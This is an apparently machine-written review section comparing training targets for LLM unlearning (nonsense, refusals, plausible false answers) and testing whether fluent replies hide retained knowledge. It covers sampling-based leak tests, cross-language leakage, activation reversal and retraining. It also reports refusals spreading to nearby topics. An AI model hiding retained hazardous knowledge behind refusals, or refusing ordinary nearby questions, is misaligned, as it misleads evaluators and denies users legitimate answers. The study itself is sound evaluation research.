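Nonsense avoids the false claim, but the privacy argument of Mekala and colleagues is strongest when the forgotten topic is a person, because nonsense can reveal that the person asked to be forgotten, which may itself be sensitive. "I don't know" works well if the model says the same about any stranger, which a developer could check by comparing the replies with those about people who were never in the training data. Any reply about a celebrity would be conspicuous, but a refusal is at least harmless.

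### Copyrighted fiction

When the forgotten topic is fiction, the best response depends on whether the user wants a story or a fact. Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model continued a sentence about Harry by writing that his friends went to play basketball. The continuation wasn't false, because a story isn't a claim about the world, and it was more useful than a refusal or nonsense would have been.

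Toufikuzzaman and colleagues include an example where nonsense seems clearly wrong. BLADE replied with a string of non-linguistic tokens when asked what would happen in an alternative ending of *The Hunger Games* in which the Careers, a group of trained fighters, have a change of heart. The question was explicitly about an ending that isn't in the book, so a model that had forgotten the novel could have made one up without misleading anyone or copying the author.

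Direct questions are different, because a reader who asks who Harry Potter is and is told that he is a British actor has been misinformed, and the publisher gains nothing from the error. Gu and colleagues' objection to substitutes holds for these questions. The best target for fiction may therefore combine invented text for writing requests with admissions of ignorance for factual questions.

### Hazardous knowledge

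A developer who removes knowledge of dangerous viruses has little reason to conceal it and may well want to announce it, so the privacy argument against nonsense and refusals mostly falls away. The harm from false answers, on the other hand, can be physical. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. Asked about it, the RMU model made up a description, and the NPO model repeated abnormal tokens. Someone who finds an old packet in a cupboard is safer with the gibberish, as Toufikuzzaman and colleagues would predict, and safer again with a refusal that sends them to a pharmacist. (The example is an odd one for unlearning, since the warning is exactly what the model ought to keep.)

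False answers might waste the time of someone trying to build a weapon, but students and doctors who ask about viruses would get them too, because the model can't reliably distinguish these users.

For hazardous knowledge, "I can't help with that" is a safer refusal to train than "I don't know" because it is true whether or not unlearning has worked. "I don't know" is false if unlearning has failed, as it did on Llama 3 8B with IDK+AP. "I can't help with that" is safer only as long as nobody takes it as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

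## Whether fluent answers hide knowledge that remains

A model that answers fluently about a forgotten topic may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have learned a new reply. If the knowledge remains, the fluent training target could be the cause, because a model can satisfy the objective by learning the reply and keeping everything else. In that case, developers should avoid fluent targets. But other objectives could leave just as much knowledge behind, with fluent answers only making it harder to notice. Developers could then keep fluent targets but would need better tests.

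### The released Who's Harry Potter model

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* describes an early audit of the model that Eldan and Russinovich released. The audit scores how familiar a text is to the model by averaging the log-probabilities of the 20% of tokens with the lowest probability under the model. Text from the training data usually scores higher because it contains fewer very improbable words.

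The researchers cut the first four novels into about 1,000 passages and scored each one under the original and the unlearned model. Successful unlearning should make a passage less familiar, but for 188 passages the two scores were within about 15% of each other. They gave the unlearned model the opening of each of these passages, sampled 20 continuations, and had GPT-4 rate their similarity to the real story. Ten passages reached at least 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence, because each opening contained 200 words of the real book and nobody knows how well a model never trained on the novels would do.

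The audit's questions provide more convincing evidence. The same comparison of scores selected 103 of the 1,000 questions that GPT-4 wrote about the series. The unlearned model's answers to these contained 23% of the words in the reference answers on average, compared with 10% for the other questions, so it still got most of them wrong. But some of its correct answers can hardly be guesses, such as "Aragog" for the name of Hagrid's giant spider and "Accio" for the spell that summons objects.

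In other answers, the model mixed a true fact with invented ones. It credited the spell "Alohomora" to the series "Magic for Good" by John G. Hartness, then correctly said that the spell unlocks doors. It placed Gringotts Bank in a "Harry Roper" series but still said that a dragon guards the vaults. This is roughly what one would expect from training on text that changes the names but keeps the plot. A reader who noticed the invented series would probably conclude that the model had forgotten the books.

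Gandikota and colleagues later tested the same released model with multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter. They adapted the questions from *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, using four options instead of two, so guessing would score 25%. They also trained their own ELM model on 3,000 extracts from the novels, and an RMU model for comparison. The third column shows how much of the original model's advantage over guessing remained in each model.

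| Model | Accuracy on Harry Potter | Advantage over guessing kept | MMLU | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B Chat | 66.4% | 100% | 47.0% | 3.6 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 58.6% | 81% | 43.1% | 3.4 |
| RMU | 51.0% | 63% | 44.2% | 3.7 |
| ELM | 38.3% | 32% | 45.3% | 3.4 |

The Who's Harry Potter model kept about four-fifths of its advantage on four-option questions, although its familiarity score for written completions had fallen by about 98% in Eldan and Russinovich's own test. These results are compatible because picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it, so a model that no longer mentions Hogwarts can still pick the name when it is listed.

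The R-PPL scores, which measure fluency, are almost the same for all four models, so they cannot be used to tell which models retain knowledge of the books. Guessing may also be too low a baseline, since a clever reader could eliminate some options without having read the books. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might have improved RMU. But neither point explains why the Who's Harry Potter model scored 20 percentage points higher than ELM.

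### Searching the activations for answers

A model might fail multiple-choice questions and still have the right answer somewhere in its activations. To check for this, Gandikota and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct option from the activations at one layer. On Zephyr-7B, probes of the ELM and RMU models did little better than chance at any layer, on both biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. Probes of the RepNoise model did better, especially on cybersecurity.

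On text about the forgotten topics, the ELM and RMU models both had activations of abnormal size in the early layers. These returned to normal by the middle layers in the ELM model but stayed abnormal through the last layer in the RMU model. Gandikota and colleagues suspect this is why the RMU model writes less fluently.

The probes are good evidence that a model can write grammatical text about a topic without retaining an easily readable answer. But a linear probe can find information only in a simple form. Gandikota and colleagues warn that models could retain harmful knowledge that their measures don't detect, and that unlearning could create a false sense of security.

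### Why one answer per question isn't enough

Scholten and colleagues pointed out that tests can miss leaks if they use only greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. If the true answer's first token has a probability of 0.18 and another token has 0.3, greedy decoding will never show the true answer. A chatbot that samples its tokens will choose that first token about once in six tries.

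The tokens after that are often much easier to predict. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had unlearned a news report on the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, the first digit had an average probability of 0.18. By the end of the price, the probability of the correct next token had risen to 0.86. Unlearning had mostly affected the start of the answer, and the model could produce the rest once it had begun.

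Their measure, leak@k, estimates how much the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers gives away. If $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer the $j$-th reply reveals, then

$$\mathrm{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

Taking the maximum of a single batch of $k$ answers would give a noisy estimate, so they sample $n=200$ answers per question and use all of them. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the 200 leak, the estimate for a question is

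$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the 200 include none of the leaks. If two of the 200 answers leak, the estimated probability of drawing at least one leak is 0.01 for $k = 1$ and 0.87 for $k = 128$.

The next table shows results on TOFU's 10% task with Llama 3.2 1B. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the true one. The entropy row shows NPO with the term that Scholten and colleagues added to make answers about the forgotten topic less varied. The last column shows the average score on questions the model should still answer.

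| Model | Greedy answer | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Retain model | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| NPO + lower entropy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the retain model, which never trained on the forgotten authors, still produced a correct answer to 62% of the questions within 128 tries, so it is risky to read the other rows as confirming that conclusion.

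Some of TOFU's questions give away the answer or have few possible answers. Singh and colleagues point out that many are yes-or-no questions, which any model will eventually get right by guessing.

The unlearned models' scores are therefore best compared with the retain model's. NPO scored 0.11 higher than the retain model with greedy decoding and 0.12 higher with 128 samples, while gradient ascent scored 0.21 higher in both cases. Repeated sampling raised every score on this benchmark but revealed little extra knowledge that the retain model lacked. Similarly, in a test on news articles, when asked for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, even a model trained without the article gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries.

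Greedy decoding can still mislead about individual questions. For one unlearned model, 81% of the questions looked safe with greedy decoding, but about 11% of the sampled answers to those questions leaked. This did not show up in the average because sampling made leaks less likely on the other 19%.

Lowering the entropy didn't help when Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Scholten and colleagues had reported almost no variation in leakage after adding their entropy term, but they used a different model and set the temperature to zero for confident answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that restricting the model to its most likely tokens kept leakage nearly constant, even at a temperature of 1.

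Two methods in the same experiment leaked far less. Partial model collapse repeatedly trains the model on its own answers, favouring those that a separate model rates higher. It scored 0.15 with 128 samples, but its score on retained questions fell to 0.24. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE (unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of the same name), adds any leaks it finds to the forget set and trains again. It scored 0.04 without losing accuracy on retained questions. The retain model scored 0.62, so the unlearned model must be avoiding true answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes guess.

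None of these methods trains on fixed "I don't know" replies, so the results don't show how often refusal-trained models leak forgotten information under repeated sampling. The closest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on biosecurity with a fifth option for admitting ignorance. The NPO model chose this option 94% of the time and the RMU model 63%, compared with 12% for the original. But Gu and colleagues found that an NPO model was just as likely to choose an irrelevant sentence about the weather, so choosing the fifth option may have little to do with ignorance.

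### Refusals in one language and answers in another

The best evidence on refusals comes from *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* by Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026). They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught a model the facts in one or more languages, and then trained it to refuse questions about 1% of the authors in the dataset. For the refusal training, they used the DPO variant of IDK with a pool of 100 refusals and a retain-KL penalty. A language model scored whether each answer matched the true one in meaning.

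In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B first learned the facts in all five languages and then learned to refuse in English only. The scores are out of 100, averaged over five choices of authors.

| Language of the question | Before unlearning | After learning to refuse in English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 7 |
| Turkish | 92 | 43 |
| German | 95 | 50 |
| Russian | 97 | 78 |
| Chinese | 100 | 92 |

This model still answered nearly all the questions in Chinese, though a developer who tested it only in English would think it had forgotten almost everything. The model was trained on the facts separately in each language, so it might store some of them separately. In that case, training it to refuse would have left the Chinese copy unaffected rather than hiding it.

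That can't be the whole explanation, because refusals also spread from a language in which the model could barely answer. A model that had learned the facts only in Turkish scored 11 on the English questions, yet training it to refuse in English lowered its Turkish score from 99 to 44. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to an internal representation that the languages share and that the later layers turn into words. Their explanation fits the results of a model that had learned the facts in English. It scored only 11 when it answered German questions in German, but 61 points higher when they told it to reply in English, because it had knowledge that it couldn't express in German.

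Comparing the models' activations before and after unlearning showed that the early and middle layers had changed little and that most of the difference was in the later layers. This suggested that unlearning had affected how the models expressed the answers more than whether they could retrieve them.

To test whether fluent answers hide knowledge that remains, researchers estimated the typical change that unlearning makes to the activations and reversed it while the unlearned model was running. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge on Qwen and 90% on Gemma 2 9B. An estimate from English questions also worked to some extent in other languages, while random changes of the same size recovered much less.

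The estimate came from other authors and contained no facts about the forgotten ones, so any answers that returned must already have been in the model. This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than a correct guess among 128 samples. However, Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the reversal using the forgotten questions, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider would achieve. The models had also learned the facts shortly before unlearning, and older knowledge may behave differently.

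Gradient ascent and NPO gave the same pattern. Neither trains the model to refuse, so at least in these experiments, the refusal target can't be the reason the knowledge remained.

### Retraining

Training an unlearned model a little more can also reveal hidden knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues trained the ELM version of Zephyr on the original forget texts. Its accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2% on biosecurity, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, and from 27.2% to 29.4% on cybersecurity, compared with 44.3% before unlearning. They conclude that retraining can bring the knowledge back, but with difficulty.

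About a third of the lost accuracy on biosecurity returned. The forget texts are biology papers, so a model that had never known any virology would presumably learn some from them. Without such a model for comparison, the test can't distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning.

Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining on text unrelated to the forgotten topics. Such text can't teach the missing facts, so any facts that return must have survived unlearning. In a harder test, they retrained on the retain set, which covers related facts. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten historical questions for Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 76%. As before, a question counts as forgotten only if the model fails every wording of it.

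| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After unrelated text | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| KL divergence in place of JSD | 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The main evidence against the view that refusals only hide knowledge comes from JensUn, which uses a bounded loss to train the model to answer "No idea". After 400 steps of unlearning, the model recovered almost none of the forgotten knowledge. The 200-step version, used for Singh and colleagues' main results, recovered 23% in the harder test, so the length of training matters a good deal.

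Singh and colleagues also retrained the model on some of the forgotten answers. After retraining on two of the five topics, it answered 5% of the questions on the other three, and 15% after much longer retraining. In another test, they removed only knowledge of the Salem witch trials, then retrained the model on up to half of the 20 questions. It recovered at most one of the remaining answers. Storing the weights at lower precision didn't bring the knowledge back either, although they cite earlier work in which it did for several other unlearning methods.

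A refusal that survives retraining could produce the same results, because a model that keeps answering "No idea" will fail the questions whether or not it still contains the answers. Reversing the change in the activations, as Xiang and colleagues did, would be a useful check on JensUn.

### Whether fluent targets cause the hiding

Some fluent targets teach the model a new reply without removing much of what it knew. This happened with Mekala and colleagues' training on plausible alternatives alone and with IDK training on Llama 3 8B.

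But the retraining results don't support a general rule that fluent targets hide knowledge. Gradient ascent has no target reply, yet about half of the forgotten answers came back. JensUn and its KL version both train towards a refusal, but after retraining on unrelated text one recovered 3% and the other 43%. The loss evidently matters more here than whether the method trains towards a refusal or has no target. ELM, which has a target for its text, also left less knowledge of Harry Potter than RMU, which has none.

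JensUn is an awkward example of a fluent method, though, because Peleg and colleagues found gibberish in about three-quarters of its answers about similar historical topics. Its results show that training towards a refusal can produce lasting forgetting, but they are weaker evidence about models that learn to refuse in complete sentences.

The evidence better supports the claim that fluency makes remaining knowledge harder to notice. A model that produces gibberish can also retain hidden knowledge, as retraining the gradient-ascent model shows, but the gibberish gives a developer a reason to keep working on it. A polite refusal in English, or a story in which Harry's friends play basketball, doesn't alert the developer to a problem.

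## What fluent objectives cost on nearby questions and general ability

Unlearning can also damage knowledge it wasn't meant to remove. The original papers mostly checked for this with broad multiple-choice tests, on which models trained with relabelling or ELM usually lost less than three points. But these tests compare the scores a model gives to a few fixed options, so they can't detect a refusal, and few of their questions are close to the forgotten topic. Written answers about similar people and events show larger losses.

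### Forgetting twenty real people

Yuan and colleagues measured these side effects using people Llama 3 8B Instruct had learned about in its original training. They chose 20 targets and built the forget set from the model's own answers to 20 questions about each. Another 40 people served as neighbours. Half of the neighbours formed the retain set, and the other half appeared only in the test. This experiment is a better check than TOFU of whether protection extends beyond the retain examples, because on TOFU the model has trained on the retain questions in the test.

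Neighbour utility in the table is the harmonic mean of the same six scores used on TOFU. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions that need short written answers, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. AP is the answer preservation loss, which makes refusals less likely on retain questions, and ME is the maximum-entropy loss.

| Method | Neighbour utility | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
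|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51% | 76% | 64% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.24 | 0.90 | 7% | 27% | 59% |
| NPO + retain training | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0% | 69% | 53% |
| IDK + retain training | 0.00 | 0.82 | 25% | 75% | 62% |
| IDK + AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 34% | 73% | 62% |
| ME + retain training | 0.49 | 0.93 | 49% | 70% | 62% |

With ordinary retain training, the IDK model refused almost every question about the neighbours, and the word overlap between its replies and the correct answers was only 0.0015. It had retained the answers, since the average token of a correct answer had a probability of 0.36, slightly higher than before unlearning. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have seen a loss of less than two points.

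Replacing ordinary retain training with AP raises neighbour utility from 0.00 to 0.53, but the model still makes more mistakes than the original. The correct answer followed from 63% of the original model's replies about the neighbours, compared with 44% for IDK + AP, 49% for ME and 48% for gradient ascent with retain training. Gradient ascent has much lower utility than ME mainly because it gives the correct answers very low probabilities. Users don't see those probabilities, but they would notice its worse performance on TriviaQA and GSM8K.

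Every method except ME did much worse on TriviaQA. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because TriviaQA's short questions and answers look like those in the forget set. The results for IDK + AP fit this explanation, since it lost 17 points on TriviaQA but only two on GSM8K, which also requires written answers but has quite different questions. NPO's score of exactly zero is harder to explain as lost knowledge, because the same model still got 53% on MMLU. The model may have stopped answering in a form that the test accepts.

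The comparison between IDK + AP and ME isn't entirely fair, because IDK + AP used twice the learning rate. Larger updates could account for some of its extra loss on TriviaQA.

### Retain training without any forgetting

Training on the retain set can by itself change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with low-rank updates and added a control model trained on the retain set without any unlearning.

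| Training with low-rank updates | Neighbour utility | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.61 | 51% |
| Retain training alone | 0.48 | 48% |
| ME + retain training | 0.46 | 44% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.41 | 12% |
| NPO + retain training | 0.21 | 2% |
| IDK + retain training | 0.00 | 46% |
| IDK + AP | 0.53 | 47% |

The control's neighbour utility fell by 0.13, and adding the ME loss lowered it by only another 0.02. So most of the drop that seems to come from ME could come from fine-tuning on answers about 20 people. Some of that drop may be harmless, because one of the six scores compares the model's replies with its earlier ones, and almost any fine-tuning changes the wording.

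For IDK with ordinary retain training, most of the loss in utility comes from the refusal target. The retain data and term are the same as in the control, but utility falls from 0.48 to zero. IDK + AP did better than the control, perhaps because AP has only a weak effect once a refusal is unlikely and so changes the answers less.

Training a model to refuse doesn't have to lower its TriviaQA score as much. With low-rank updates, IDK + AP scored 47% instead of 34%, and its forget efficacy stayed at 0.82.

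### Running out of retain data

Developers may receive deletion requests one after another. Yuan and colleagues simulated this by removing 10% of TOFU nine times, and IDK + AP eventually failed. By the last round, the requests covered 3,600 question-answer pairs, leaving only 400 to retain.

The refusal target was the same in every round, so it can't explain the late decline by itself. The retain set also seems to have contributed, since adding unrelated instructions from Alpaca prevented most of the decline. It is still unclear how to choose such examples when the forget set is much larger than the retain set.

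IDK + AP had no such trouble in a milder test that removed 1% of the data ten times. NPO did, even though its utility had stayed acceptable when it forgot 10% at once. Each new round uses the previous round's model as NPO's reference model, which restores the loss to full strength. Keeping the original model as the reference stabilised NPO's utility, but the developer would have to store a model that still contains the deleted data. AltPO uses a reference model in the same way, so it may have the same problem.

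### Refusals near the forgotten topics

The damage can also differ from one neighbouring topic to another. Singh and colleagues checked how far refusals had spread in a model trained with JensUn to answer "No idea" about five historical topics. They asked it 400 questions on related subjects, each in ten wordings, and examined all 4,000 replies. None contained the exact words "No idea", but 3.4% were other refusals and 0.8% were repeated fragments of a refusal, for a total of 4.2%.

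| Subject of the question | Refusals and broken refusals |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
| Subjects close to the Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| Subjects close to the Cod Wars | 9.0% |

The model refused to answer at least one wording of about 12% of the questions. For a user interested in the history of fishing disputes, the refusal rate on topics close to the Cod Wars matters more than the average.

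These rates are probably too low for questions the model hasn't seen, because all 400 questions came from the retain set used in training. The next table compares accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 100 new ones about related subjects. It uses versions of the models trained on only one wording of each question. The new questions were easier for the original model, so each result should be compared with the top row.

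| Method | Questions from training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 60% |
| SimNPO + retain training | 70% | 45% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 59% | 49% |
| JensUn | 49% | 50% |
| RMU | 52% | 59% |

SimNPO gained about 18 points on the retain questions it had trained on and lost about 15 on new ones. Ordinary retain training teaches the model the correct answers to these questions, so a test that reuses them can show an improvement even as the model gets worse on related questions. JensUn's retain term only trains the model to keep its original predictions, but JensUn still lost more on new questions. Its main version, which trained on several wordings of each question, lost only four points on new questions.

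Giving the retain term more weight didn't help much either. When Singh and colleagues raised its weight tenfold, JensUn's accuracy on the training questions rose by about one point, but its accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 0% to 48%. They attribute the larger losses on RWKU, the benchmark about public figures, to its completely different retain sets for training and testing.

### Narrow forgetting and broad retention

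Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as an asymmetric generalisation problem. The model should forget a short list of facts, however they are worded, and retain everything else it knows, which no dataset can list. It therefore has to learn from the retain examples where forgetting should stop, including on subjects those examples don't mention.

If the word "Challenger" appears only in questions about the 1986 shuttle disaster, a model can get a low forget loss by reacting to the word itself. Peleg and colleagues asked several models which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After training on narrow data, the JensUn model began its reply with "No double", and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". The RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the word in lower case.

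To test the effect of the data, they collected 25 facts about the disaster and wrote three kinds of question about each. A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the event. An indirect question refers to the event only through clues such as its date, and they used this kind only in the test.

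The retain questions cover 16 levels of closeness to the disaster, from other facts about the same shuttle to other missions and accidents. The five most distant levels appear only in the test. Other questions share the form or the words of the forget questions, or test general knowledge. One is about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres.

They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on either this broad data or a narrow version, which had only direct forget questions and retain questions from five of the levels. The narrow version left out other facts about the shuttle itself. They evaluated both groups of models on the same broad test.

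| Method | Facts still revealed, narrow data | Facts still revealed, broad data | Retain accuracy, narrow data | Retain accuracy, broad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 16% | 4% | 24% | 45% |
| NPO + retain training | 96% | 12% | 41% | 40% |
| Primal-dual method (uniform target) | 92% | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 46% | 49% |
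| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47% | 51% |

Broad data improved forgetting for every method in the table and retention for all except NPO. Peleg and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each dataset, and gradient ascent's large gain is partly due to a rate ten times lower with the broad data. JensUn gives a fairer comparison because it retained more with the broad data despite a higher learning rate.

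Training on narrow data most clearly hurts answers to the questions closest to the forgotten topic. The original model correctly answered 44% of questions about other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. JensUn++ answered none of them after training on the narrow data and 36% after training on the broad data. Its refusal target was the same both times, so the examples missing from the narrow data are the likely cause. The test had only 25 such questions, but a drop from 11 correct answers to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

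After narrow training, NPO's accuracy rose from 28% to 77% on its own retain questions but fell from 36% to 21% on new questions from the same five levels. A test using only the retain questions would have missed this drop.

Broad data protects some subjects better than others. When the models forgot four topics one after another, JensUn's accuracy fell by 19 points on the closest questions and four on the most distant ones. JensUn++ lost five points on the closest questions and three on the most distant.

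### Changing the target with the same retain data

The wording of a refusal had a much smaller effect. Peleg and colleagues trained JensUn++ on the same broad data with different opening words before the refusal. Retain accuracy was 50.5% with "Unfortunately", 48.8% with "Sorry" and 47.5% with "Actually", compared with 51.1% for the original model. Without an opening word, it was 49.2%, but the model still revealed 8% of the facts it was meant to forget.

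Removing one kind of retain question at a time lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 48.5% without the questions that shared the form of the forget questions, to 49.5% without those that shared their words, and to 50.0% without the general-knowledge questions. These differences are too small to support a firm ranking, but removing the questions of the same form lowered accuracy most, which fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation for TriviaQA.

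These causes are harder to separate for plausible false answers, because none of these experiments included relabelling, AltPO or ELM. When Ye and colleagues applied AltPO to real people, it did a lot of damage outside the forget set, possibly because they trained without a retain term. Training on the same false answers with a broad retain set would show how much of the damage comes from the answers themselves.
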